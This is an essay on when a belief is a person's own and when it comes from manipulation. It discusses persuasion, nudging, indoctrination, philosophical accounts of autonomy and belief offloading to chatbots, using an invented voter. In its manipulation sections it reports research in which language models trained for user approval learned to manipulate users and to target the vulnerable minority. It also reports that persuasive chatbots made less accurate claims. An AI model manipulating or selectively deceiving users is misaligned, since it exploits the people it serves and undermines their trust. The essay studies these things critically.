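# Whether a belief is one's own or the product of manipulation, and what self-examination can show

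## How do persuasion, manipulation and indoctrination differ?

People get most of their beliefs from others, including parents, teachers, friends, news media and, more recently, social media feeds and chatbots. Some of these sources change minds in ways that have little to do with whether the resulting belief is true. Philosophers call a belief autonomous when it is the person's own in the sense that matters, but they disagree about what that sense is. Psychologists and political scientists study how well people can tell what has influenced them. Both groups need to distinguish kinds of influence, because being influenced by other people cannot in itself be the problem.

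### The thinker who takes nobody's word

Very few beliefs are a person's own on the simplest account, which requires that she worked them out without help. A person knows her date of birth, for example, because her parents told her. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses for every case in which one person tells another something, not only in court. Cardiff University's *Socializing Intellectual Autonomy* (2020) adds beliefs about science, history and current events, which nobody could gather alone because nobody can be an anthropologist, a historian, a mathematician and an investigative journalist at once. Even someone who tried to learn everything for herself would use algebra, microscopes and a periodic table that she owes to others.

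The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (2006) described the supposed ideal as a person who "takes no one else's word for anything". Matheson and Lougheed's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the subject, quotes her verdict that a human being who tried to live this way would be "either paranoid, or severely cognitively lacking, or deeply rationally incoherent". Zagzebski's *Ethical and epistemic egoism and the ideal of autonomy* (2007) describes a similar person, who never believes anything on testimony and demands a proof she can check with her own faculties, and also argues that the ideal is incoherent. Such a thinker cannot test her own eyesight and memory without using them, and whatever leads her to trust them anyway is about as good a reason to trust her neighbour's eyesight and memory.

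A weaker standard, from T. M. Scanlon, whom Matheson and Lougheed also quote, is still defensible. It allows an autonomous person to rely on other people's judgment as long as she can give independent reasons for thinking it likely to be correct. This shifts attention from whether other people influenced a belief to how they influenced it.

### Persuasion

Persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word this way and contrasts it with manipulation, which skips that process. For example, a friend persuades by saying that a rent cap will lead landlords to sell their flats, showing the figures and waiting for an answer.

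The definition depends heavily on the phrase "can inspect", and how well someone can inspect reasons is a matter of degree. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 adults in the UK across 707 political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. With the instruction to supply facts, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the persuasive conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average. Participants could inspect any one claim, but hardly anyone could have inspected them all in that time. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This has the form of persuasion, since the person receives reasons and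 may refuse them, but that form protects a listener who cannot keep up with the reasons less than the definition suggests.

### Manipulation

Manipulation means changing someone's mind by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, often while hiding the purpose. It does not require a lie. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and so tells her true stories about recent crashes, which leave her with a false idea of the danger.

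Philosophers dispute nearly every part of the definition of manipulation, including how it relates to reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) opens with ten everyday tactics, among them exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgment so that she relies on the manipulator's). None of the ten would count if manipulation had to bypass reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising and hypnosis do. But a definition that covered any non-rational influence would include showing people graphic pictures of smokers' diseases and dressing well for an interview.

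The view that manipulation works through reasoning and corrupts it fits most cases of belief better. Claudia Mills, one of the philosophers Noggle discusses, describes the manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good". Iago drops a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello, and Othello draws the false conclusion himself. So a manipulated person may have reasons for her belief and be able to recite them fluently. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulator must know that the reasons are bad. Mills thinks the manipulator must, so someone who sincerely passes on a worthless argument is not manipulating. Others judge by whether the reasons are in fact faulty, whatever the speaker thinks of them.

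Researchers disagree about whether manipulation must be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, and recent AI research often follows them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see. Carroll and colleagues also lean toward requiring covertness. On their view, someone who knows of the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Noggle replies that some manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips, is done openly, as when a teenager nags for a new phone without hiding the nagging or its aim.

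The nagging example gives less reason to think that beliefs can be manipulated openly. A parent can buy the phone to get some peace and still think it unnecessary, so the pressure has changed the parent's behavior but not the belief. To believe something because of a bad reason, a person usually has to miss that the reason is bad. Guilt trips are stronger evidence, because someone may see that a relative is trying to make her feel guilty and still come to believe that she behaved badly. Manipulating beliefs therefore typically involves hiding but doesn't require it, which is why the definition above includes "often".

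### Manipulation without a manipulator

The remaining dispute is about what a manipulator must intend. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way, even without being aware of that aim, and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

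Recommendation systems, the software that selects and orders what each user sees, make the question harder because they can influence people in ways nobody chose. A system set to maximise engagement, measured by clicks or viewing time, tries out different content on many users and shows more of whatever increases it. If angry posts do, the system will promote them, even though nobody at the company decided to make anyone angry. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a long video series that viewers keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. They distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to influence people whenever doing so would improve its score in training. Intent, which they define without reference to consciousness, requires the system to arrive at the behaviour through something like planning how it will affect the objective. A system with an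 incentive may still not influence people, because it may have too little data or capacity to find the behaviour that would.

Companies have had to demote angry and clickbait content by hand, as one would expect if their systems had been promoting it. Carroll and colleagues treat this as only some evidence that this happened on real platforms, because the way content spreads between users, and the supply of and demand for it, could explain much of the same pattern. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a later paper by Williams and Carroll (2024), shows that the mechanism works at least in simulation. Language models trained to earn approval from simulated users reliably became manipulative. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

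It is an open question whether this counts as manipulation. Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several answers. One could drop the requirement of intent, deny that such systems manipulate, allow a looser sense of the word, or attribute the fault to careless designers. The choice matters a good deal for assigning blame, but less for a person examining her own beliefs. If a post reached her because it could hold her attention, it reached her for a reason unconnected with its truth, whether or not anyone planned it.

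### Nudging

A nudge is a deliberate change in how someone presents a choice that predictably shifts what people choose without changing their options or financial incentives. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler introduced the term for influences meant to help people choose better. A surgeon who says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, rather than a 10% death rate, is nudging the patient toward it.

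Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to give either the survival figure or the mortality figure, or at least give one first. Noggle replies that a passenger on a packed subway train is bound to bump into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The same argument applies to social media feeds, where some post must come first and the question is what puts it there. Nudges mostly act on choices, but the surgeon's framing also acts on a belief, since a patient who hears only the survival figure may think the operation safer than she otherwise would.

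### Indoctrination

Indoctrination is a sustained programme that instils both beliefs and resistance to evidence against them. A sect does both when it teaches its members that outsiders will lie to test their faith, because members then take each criticism they hear as confirmation of the teaching. Philosophers of education have generally treated indoctrination as teaching gone wrong. Raimondi (2021), in *An Epistemological Account of Indoctrination*, instead treats it as a form of manipulation that targets how a person responds to reasons. On this account, indoctrination leaves a person with a defective pattern of reasoning that preserves and reinforces itself. Raimondi finds this pattern in cases as different as the mass propaganda of the Third Reich and small closed communities around a single leader.

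The same pattern can also arise spontaneously, without an indoctrinator, as in Raimondi's examples of echo chambers and what she calls sticky beliefs. In indoctrination, someone creates it because it suits them. So the person's state of mind may be much the same in both cases, and the difference is in how it came about. Whether that history is a reason to doubt the belief is a separate question. The account also explains why giving an indoctrinated person better evidence tends to fail. The person interprets the new evidence through the same pattern, and Raimondi argues that their views may harden as a result.

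### A voter who changed her mind

People rarely change their minds because of only one kind of influence. Anna, an invented voter, rated her support for a rent cap at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 in January, and at 35 in April. In between, a friend argued with her about it several times, mostly with good arguments but once with a figure he had misremembered. Her feed filled with posts about landlords leaving the market because she had lingered on the first few. She also asked a chatbot to explain the issue, read a page of statistics and checked two of them.

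Rent control is a useful example because public opinion on it is lopsided but can be changed. Brandts, Busom and Lopez-Mayan (2025), in *Do giving voice and social information help in revising a misconception*, cite polls showing 75% support in Spain and 71% in both Germany and the UK, while academic research largely agrees that rent control shrinks the supply of rental housing over time. Dolls, Schüle and Windsteiger (2025) tested arguments on 18,000 people in Germany. Arguments about bad effects on prices and supply lowered support, and the argument that controls can prevent the displacement of poorer tenants raised it. Müller, in *Why Do People Demand Rent Control*, found that the largest drop in support came from telling people that economists reject the policy, which relies purely on testimony. Three weeks later, the effect persisted only among people who trust experts.

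So Anna has moved toward the expert view. Her new opinion may well be correct and still have come more from her feed than from her friend's arguments, so we cannot tell whether it is her own by checking whether it is true.

Is her April opinion her own, and does that depend on how she formed it? If part of that process was flawed, should she give up the opinion? Can she learn what changed her mind through introspection, and would she even remember that she used to think otherwise? Could she have noticed a chatbot steering her, how far could a feed have shifted her opinion, and would a warning have helped? Which checks on her beliefs are worth making, and how much would it prove if she found nothing?

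### How an experiment isolates influence

We cannot tell from Anna's history which of the three sources changed her mind, because they all acted over the same months, along with whatever else happened to her. A randomised experiment avoids this problem for groups of people. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive an influence or not. The assignment does not depend on age, politics or prior opinion, so with enough people the groups start out nearly alike. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in three groups. Their average attitudes before treatment were 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the groups also matched closely on age and political leaning. If such groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the influence caused the difference.

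The effect is the treated group's average minus the control group's average. In the final study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with leading models of early 2025 produced effects of roughly 9 to 12 points. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Because studies use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. In the 1,500-person experiment, the SD of the starting attitudes was about 25 points, so a 10-point shift is 10/25, or 0.4 SD. If the answers followed a bell curve, that shift would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 66% of it.

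Both figures are averages, and an average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. Anna moved 35 points, or 1.4 SD, which is over three times the typical effect of a chatbot conversation. This comparison can't show whether the chatbot caused her shift, because she may be one of the people it moves a great deal, and her friend and her feed were also influencing her during the same three months.

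## What makes a belief a person's own?

Anna cannot tell from her own history which influence moved her from 70 to 35. Philosophers disagree about whether she needs to know this to tell whether the April opinion is hers. On a present-state account, a belief's autonomy depends only on the person's mind as it is now, so what moved Anna doesn't matter. On a historical account, autonomy depends partly on how she acquired the belief. Philosophers developed most of these accounts for desires and actions, and applying them to beliefs has required some changes.

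### Endorsement on reflection

The best-known present-state account is Harry Frankfurt's. He holds that a desire is a person's own if she wishes to have it, wishes it to move her to act, and has no further wish to be rid of those wishes. On this account, an addict's craving is her own if she has no objection to it, but not if she hates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) groups this view with others on which a motive is autonomous when it agrees with the person's own point of view, regardless of whether that point of view is rational or where it came from.

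Gerald Dworkin's version covers beliefs as well as desires. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, gives Dworkin's two conditions as authenticity and procedural independence. Authenticity means that the person identifies with the attitude after reflecting on it critically. Procedural independence means that no influence has made this reflection "in some way alien to the individual". Authenticity concerns the person's present attitude, but checking her procedural independence requires looking at what other people have done to her.

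*Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own* (Sayre-McCord and Smith 2014) points out that Frankfurt's test is hard to apply to beliefs. Wanting to believe something sounds more like wishful thinking than like owning the belief. One could instead require the person to believe that she has the belief and that it guides her actions, but this would exclude beliefs she doesn't know she has and beliefs that don't affect what she does.

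Michael Bratman's account applies better to beliefs. It would make a belief one's own if one has a policy of treating its content as a reason. Anna would meet this condition if she had a policy of counting the shrinking supply of flats against any politician who proposed a rent cap. Sayre-McCord and Smith object that someone might follow such a policy while thinking that the consideration isn't a reason, and it is hard to see how that would make the belief their own.

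### Stability and responsiveness to reasons

Their own solution is to separate the question of whether a belief is characteristic of a person from the question of whether it is autonomous. A belief is characteristic of someone if it would survive new experience, information and reflection. They imagine a mother who is equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest Australian Rules football team. Many kinds of news could change her mind about the Swans, but almost nothing could change it about her son, because she doesn't base that belief on evidence.

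Only the belief about her son is her own in this sense, and it would still be her own even if brainwashing had fixed it in place. Sayre-McCord and Smith accept this because they think that being one's own in this sense doesn't count in a belief's favor. People can also be wrong about which beliefs are characteristic of them, as when someone sincerely denies holding the sexist beliefs that shape what he says and does.

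Autonomy also requires that the person respond to the reasons she has. She may still be mistaken if her evidence is misleading. By these standards, Anna's opinion has changed too much in three months to be characteristic of her yet. But it may still be autonomous if it would change again when she saw good evidence, such as sound research showing that a particular kind of cap had left supply unchanged.

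One objection is that requiring responsiveness to reasons demands too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with Othello. Even if he had been too jealous to weigh the reasons for thinking his wife faithful, killing her would still have been his own act. Some philosophers therefore require only that a person can evaluate her attitudes in light of her other beliefs and desires, and adjust them accordingly, even if many of those beliefs are false.

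### Manipulated endorsement

A manipulator could make someone pass any of these present-state tests. Brainwashing could give her both an attitude and her endorsement of it, and could even make that endorsement respond well to reasons. Alfred Mele argues from cases in which two people have identical minds, but one formed her attitudes in the ordinary way and the other got hers from brainwashers. If only the first is autonomous, autonomy depends on more than the present state of a person's mind.

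A defender of a present-state account can deny that the twins differ, since the brainwashed twin will reason as well as the other from now on. Upbringing and schooling shape everyone's reasoning, so a historical account has to say which causes undermine autonomy and which don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that this is hard to do without relying on the idea of autonomy that needs explaining.

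For John Christman, whether an attitude is a person's own depends on her reaction to how it developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes an early version, on which a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's later version depends instead on whether she would now feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected on an accurate account of how it arose.

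Christman describes a woman who has rejected many of the habits she acquired from someone who abused her in childhood. She loves playing the piano and doesn't remember that the same person taught her. Christman concludes that she isn't autonomous with respect to her playing, because she would feel alienated from it if she knew. She would have difficulty applying this test to herself, since she has forgotten who taught her. Christman's *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* discusses the wider problem that accounts relying on self-reflection appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

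### A thermometer in the head

In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter (2020) applies the historical approach to beliefs and asks what kind of autonomy a belief needs in order to be knowledge. Carter starts from a story that the philosopher Keith Lehrer published in 1990. A surgeon implants a tiny, accurate thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp, along with a computer that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp doesn't know the device is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks them. He correctly thinks it is 104 degrees. Most philosophers who study knowledge say that he doesn't know this, even though the device is very reliable.

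They disagree about why. Lehrer and William Alston think Truetemp lacks a second belief that would justify the first. For Lehrer the missing belief is that the process is reliable, and for Alston it is any belief that could serve as a good reason to think it is 104 degrees. Carter therefore imagines a deluxe device that also instils the missing belief and makes Truetemp base his temperature belief on it. Truetemp now has a reason and could give it if asked. But Carter argues that if a belief that a gadget compels isn't knowledge, supporting it with another belief that the same gadget compels can't make it knowledge.

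John Greco and Duncan Pritchard explain this differently. They think that someone knows something only if she gets it right through a cognitive ability of her own, which must be integrated with the rest of her mind. For Greco this means at least that the ability is sensitive to her other ways of forming beliefs, as when someone sees a stick that looks bent in water and remembers that water distorts how things look. Truetemp's device works independently of everything else he believes, so on their view he lacks knowledge in both versions of the story. Carter's next device, the super-deluxe, rewires Truetemp's mind so that his disposition to form beliefs about the temperature is integrated too. Truetemp now has the ability, but the device compels him to use it in a way that leads to the belief, and Carter thinks he still doesn't know the temperature.

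That leaves three options:

- Agree that Truetemp doesn't know, and look for a condition on justification or ability that no future device could satisfy.
- Accept that Truetemp knows the temperature after all.
- Agree that he doesn't know, but deny that there is any such condition to find. Knowledge must then require something of a different kind.

Carter takes the third option and calls what is missing epistemic autonomy. The argument is not a proof, because two upgrades don't show that someone could always design another. The intuition that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature also weakens as the device improves. If he had been born with the super-deluxe ability, few people would hesitate to say that he knew it. This could support Carter, since the two cases differ only in how Truetemp got the ability, or it could be a reason to doubt that he is still ignorant after the second upgrade.

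### Twins and disowned beliefs

Carter argues against present-state accounts with a version of Mele's twins. Ann believes that Cicero's scribe was named Tiro because she read it in a book. Beth believes it because scientists brainwashed her until her psychology matched Ann's exactly, at least on Roman history. Carter thinks it is clear that Ann knows this and Beth doesn't, and concludes that the autonomy required for knowledge can't depend only on a person's present mind. The two women may still be equally justified, and whether Beth should lose confidence if she found out about the scientists is a separate question.

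Carter also argues that Christman's test gives the wrong results for beliefs. Suppose Truetemp learns yesterday's temperature from an expert meteorologist, and then feels alienated from the belief because a meteorologist treated him badly when he was a child. The belief would fail the test, though there was nothing wrong with how he got it. Now suppose instead that Truetemp is enthusiastic about merging humans with machines. He would happily accept thoughts from the implant as his own, but his enthusiasm shouldn't decide whether he knows the temperature.

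Christman's test also requires that the person can realistically imagine an alternative to the attitude. Carter says this would rule out knowledge of mathematics, because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. This objection is less convincing, because anyone who has got a sum wrong can imagine believing a different answer.

The examples of the meteorologist and the enthusiast show that whether people disown a belief depends on their tastes as well as its history. If Anna distrusts technology companies, she may disown her April opinion when she learns that her feed promoted it, while another voter who saw the same posts but likes those companies may not.

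### Bypassing and shedding

Carter's own condition adapts one of Mele's. In its first version, a belief lacks autonomy if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her cognitive faculties and, as a result, she can't give it up. Carter then makes three changes:

- A device implanted in infancy would have no developed faculties to bypass, so the condition also covers processes that pre-empt them.
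- Truetemp might choose in advance which beliefs the device will give him, but do so when very drunk, or by tossing a coin in a room with no information. He would be using his faculties, but not in a state or situation in which they work properly. Carter therefore replaces faculties with competences, which a person can exercise only in a suitable state and situation.
- A bolt of lightning might happen to rearrange Truetemp's brain and remove the belief. To set aside such remote possibilities, the condition asks whether he can give up the belief easily enough.

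In the final version, a belief is autonomous unless the person acquired it in a way that bypassed or pre-empted her cognitive competences and, as a result, she cannot give it up easily enough.

To show why the ability to give up a belief matters, Carter describes a Truetemp who could easily drop the belief, but who examines it, finds that the device is reliable and decides to keep it. It is no longer obvious that he lacks knowledge. But this Truetemp can not only drop the belief, he also has his own evidence that the device is accurate, and that evidence alone might explain the difference.

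The condition also fits badly with the case of Ann and Beth. Ann would presumably drop her belief about Tiro if a historian corrected her. If Beth's mind matches Ann's, she would drop it just as readily, unless the scientists restored it. Beth's belief would therefore count as autonomous despite the brainwashing. Carter's condition can separate the twins only if both would find the belief hard to give up and only Beth's difficulty comes from the brainwashing. History thus matters much less under this condition than the example suggests, because a bad history removes autonomy only when the belief also resists revision.

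### The reply that Truetemp knows

Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*, argues that Lehrer's Truetemp story misleads readers by leaving out too much. People who gain a new perceptual faculty normally go through a long and difficult adaptation, in which they acquire new cognitive skills and their neural circuitry reorganises. Truetemp's surgeon would have had to bring all of this about, which takes far more than implanting a device under his scalp. Beebe finds that readers who realise this no longer think Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified.

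Jennifer Nagel, whom Carter also discusses, agrees that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, but only because accepting thoughts without reflection is not a reliable way to form beliefs, even if the thermometer is reliable. If either Beebe or Nagel is right, the Truetemp case gives no reason to add a special autonomy condition to knowledge. The argument for such a condition would then rest mainly on Ann and Beth, and someone who thinks Truetemp knows the temperature may well think Beth knows the name of Cicero's scribe.

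### Partly autonomous beliefs

Truetemp's device determines what he believes about the temperature, whereas none of Anna's sources had that much control over her. In *Partially Autonomous Belief*, Schwengerer argues that an influence can partly bypass someone's competences. His main example is processing fluency, or how quickly and easily people take in information. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Lima is in Peru" true when the text's colour stood out from the background. Other experiments have found that rhyming sayings seem more accurate than non-rhyming equivalents, and that repeated claims seem more likely to be true. A sentence's colour is no evidence that it is true, but readers also use their memory and reasoning, so the resulting belief comes partly from their competences and partly from fluency.

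Schwengerer compares two invented people who want to know why jobs are scarce. Some politicians blame an intricate conspiracy, while others blame a recession and repeat this in simple, rhyming slogans. Tom thinks through the arguments, which would not have convinced him by themselves. But the recession story is so easy to follow that it feels obviously right to him, and he becomes too confident to change his mind easily. Ella, an economist, finds the slogans just as easy to follow, but the arguments would have convinced her anyway.

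Schwengerer concludes that Ella knows the cause and Tom doesn't, even if the recession is to blame and Tom has good grounds for thinking so. He therefore extends Carter's condition to cases like Tom's, in which a person uses her competences but they don't by themselves determine whether she forms the belief. Although he argues that bypassing comes in degrees, under the new condition a belief is still either autonomous or not.

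Anna is more like Tom and Ella than like Truetemp. Suppose her friend's arguments and the statistics would have brought her from 70 to 50, and seeing the same claim repeatedly in her feed took her down to 35. Her reasoning would then explain why she stopped supporting the cap, but not why she came to oppose it. To find out whether this happened, she would need to know what she would think now if she had never seen the posts.

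### Nudged choices

Nudging raises a similar question about choices. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch (2023) distinguishes sovereignty, meaning that a choice is up to the person, from non-alienation, meaning that it fits her deep commitments. His example is a man who keeps kosher but is sometimes tempted by the bacon in a cafeteria. To help him, the owner moves the bacon away from eye level. The man can still take it, so he keeps his sovereignty, and by leaving it he acts on his commitments. Enoch argues that the man's autonomy suffers anyway, because the owner's placement of the bacon, rather than the man's own control over the choice, explains why he keeps to his commitments. He compares this to a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke, so that the archer's skill doesn't explain the success.

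Enoch also thinks autonomy comes in degrees, and that a choice is less autonomous the more of it the nudge explains. Suppose an employer gives her staff good reasons to save for retirement, but speaks in a deep voice because she knows people trust deep voices. She is partly persuading them and partly nudging them. Enoch thinks intention matters too. If the cafeteria owner had put the bacon out of sight for no particular reason, the man's autonomy would suffer less or not at all, because the placement would usually not be a salient part of the explanation for his choice. The role of intention is harder to accept for beliefs, since a feed can sway Anna's opinion without anyone intending it.

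In a companion draft, Enoch also doubts that thinking for oneself has the same value for beliefs as for choices. Someone can reasonably choose their own partner even if their mother would choose better, but they can't reasonably stick to their view about whether a formula is a theorem while accepting that a colleague who disagrees is more likely to be right. So if economists are better judges of rent caps than Anna is, insisting on her own judgment doesn't help her reach the truth.

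### What self-audit can settle

The accounts require Anna to find out very different things.

| Account | Question about the April opinion | What she needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Does she stand behind it on reflection? | Her present attitude and, for Dworkin, whether anything distorted her reflection |
| Responsiveness to reasons (Sayre-McCord and Smith) | Would good evidence move it? | How she reacts to the best case for a rent cap |
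| Disowning (Christman) | Would she feel alienated from it if she knew how it arose? | An accurate history, and her reaction to it |
| Bypassing and shedding (Carter) | Did something bypass her competences and leave her stuck with it? | Whether she can drop it and, if not, why not |
| Decisive competences (Schwengerer) | If she can't easily drop it, would her reasoning alone have produced it? | What she would have believed without the posts |

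If history matters, a person can't tell whether her belief is autonomous by inspecting her present mind. Beth would find the same things in her mind as Ann, including, if the scientists were thorough, an apparent memory of reading about Tiro in a book. She could learn the truth only from outside evidence, such as the scientists' records. Something similar could happen without brainwashing. Two voters might both remember being convinced by a friend's argument, though one of them was convinced mostly by the feed.

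If only Anna's present state of mind matters, she doesn't need to know what led her to her opinion. She can look for the strongest arguments in favour of a rent cap and see whether her opinion changes. On this view, if it survives a fair test, it becomes her own even if the feed put it there. This assumes that nobody also instilled the standards she uses to test it.

Carter's condition falls between these positions. It counts Anna's opinion as autonomous, whatever its history, if she can easily give it up, so she could start by checking how firmly she holds it. Her move from 70 to 35 shows that she could give up her January opinion, but it doesn't show that she could give up the new one. If the new one is hard to give up, she may have good evidence for it, or something may have bypassed her reasoning, and she would have to look into its history to tell which.

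### Taking over beliefs from a chatbot

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) define belief offloading as using an outside source, such as a chatbot, to form, maintain or revise one's beliefs. They set three conditions: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the chatbot wrote, she goes on to reason from it or act on it, and her later thinking stays consistent with it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

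They contrast offloading with delegation, in which someone asks a chatbot to collect the arguments for and against a policy and then makes up her own mind. In offloading, she accepts a claim mainly because the chatbot endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the chatbot keeps affirming it. In one of their examples, a citizen asks an AI system whether a policy is justified, accepts the system's premises, repeats its framing to other people and eventually adopts the values behind it. This counts as offloading even if she feels throughout that she is thinking for herself, because offloading depends on what caused the belief, not on whether she is aware of the cause.

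The three conditions alone are too broad to identify a problem. A student who learns chemistry from a textbook also adopts beliefs because of it, uses them and keeps them. Guingrich and colleagues try to exclude ordinary testimony by requiring that the chatbot generate or frame the claim in a way the person would not have come up with herself, but a good teacher does that too. The contrast with delegation is more useful because it depends on whether the person or the chatbot has the final say.

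A chatbot that supplies a conclusion and reasons for it resembles Carter's deluxe device. If it told Anna that rent caps shrink the supply of flats and gave her three reasons, she could repeat all three, but having reasons would no more show that the belief is her own than it does in Truetemp's case. But the chatbot doesn't compel her to believe anything. She uses her competences to follow its explanation and can usually drop the conclusion later, so most offloaded beliefs would count as autonomous by Carter's condition. For beliefs that become hard to drop, Schwengerer's version is stricter, because chatbots write fluently and the ease of reading may have been decisive. On Sayre-McCord and Smith's account, an offloaded belief becomes more characteristic of her the longer it lasts, whether or not it is autonomous.

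Anna's choice to ask the chatbot does not settle the matter either. Carter points out that someone who chooses to take hallucinogenic drugs and then crashes a car is responsible for the crash, while someone forced to take them is not. Yet if Truetemp had paid for his own operation, he would know no more about the temperature than before. Choosing a source can make a person responsible for relying on it without turning the beliefs she gets from it into knowledge.

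Anna checked two statistics herself, so she did not leave everything to the chatbot. To find out more, she could ask whether her opinion would go back up to 70 if the chatbot now told her, without new evidence, that rent caps work well. If it would, her opinion depended on the chatbot's endorsement rather than on the reasons she can recite. Relying on the chatbot might still be sensible if she has good grounds for thinking it reliable, but she should not mistake trusting a source for being convinced by the arguments.

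## Is a belief's origin a reason to doubt it?

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, largely because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", hold because of what the words mean, while synthetic truths, such as "some bachelors are tall", also depend on how the world is. Both groups of philosophers knew the same arguments. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) quotes Cohen, who found it "disturbing" that he accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, since that was "no reason to think that the distinction is sound".

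"You only believe that because you went to Oxford" is an origin challenge. Anna would face one if someone told her she only opposes the rent cap because of her feed. On historical accounts of autonomy, such an origin might stop the opinion from being her own. That is separate from whether she should be less confident that the opinion is true, because a belief can be entirely a person's own and still be badly supported.

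*Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief* (DiPaolo and Simpson, 2016) sets out the principle behind Cohen's answer: a person lacks good reason to prefer her view to a rival one unless she can justifiably think that her grounds are better than those of the rival's supporters. Cohen, who had a Marxist upbringing, thought that many people who keep the political or religious beliefs they grew up with violate this principle and are therefore irrational. A review of his book in *New Left Review* called this strained, since few people would call their beliefs irrational just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong.

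### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Whether rent caps shrink the supply of flats depends on what landlords and tenants do, not on Anna's feed. Ronald Dworkin used a similar argument to dismiss all challenges based on a belief's origin. He argued that a person either has good reasons for her belief or doesn't, and if she does, she can count it as "a piece of luck" that her upbringing led her to the right view.

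Vavova replies that this would let people ignore even obvious signs of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt that belief, although hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital. Someone who discovers that her favourite biology textbook is badly out of date should likewise doubt what she learned from it. It is a fallacy to conclude that a belief is false merely because its source was bad, but not to conclude that one had less reason to hold it than one thought.

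Saying that someone believes something "because" of a certain fact also leaves open whether that fact is a good ground for the belief or merely its cause. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it. In Turri's *Believing For a Reason*, a juror who has followed the trial closely has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty, but she ignores them and believes it because a coin came up heads. If she found this out, she could go back to the evidence and base her belief on that instead.

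Anna could do the same only if her feed left her able to weigh the evidence fairly. In Cohen's case, students at both universities knew the arguments but differed in how strong they found them. The problem also arises outside philosophy. McKenna's *Irrelevant Cultural Influences on Belief* discusses psychological research suggesting that cultural background drives people's attitudes to politically charged science, such as research on global warming.

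### Disagreement

White and Andreas Mogensen think that challenges based on a belief's origin have force only because they draw attention to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because clever, well-informed people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion, and how he reached his own gives him no further reason to worry.

White considers a version of the case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that this is because thoughtful people who heard the other side's case would find it convincing. The worry therefore still comes from disagreement, though the disagreement is hypothetical. Mogensen calls such disagreement "arbitrarily absent" and thinks it can count as much as actual disagreement.

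Vavova objects that possible disagreement may accompany every worrying influence without being what makes it worrying. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but people who found out should still doubt what he had taught them. Similarly, evolution might have given humans certain beliefs because they helped survival rather than because they were true. It would hardly reassure us to learn that, had evolution gone differently, there might be only creatures like slugs, which are incapable of disagreeing.

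Anna's case supports Vavova. Anna already knew that many people favour rent caps. When she learns how her feed selected posts, she learns something about her own evidence but doesn't learn of any new disagreement. White could reply that Anna now knows that people who saw other posts would disagree with her. But their disagreement matters here because they may have seen a fairer selection, so the way the feed selected posts still explains why she has reason to doubt her belief.

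### Falling short of one's own standards

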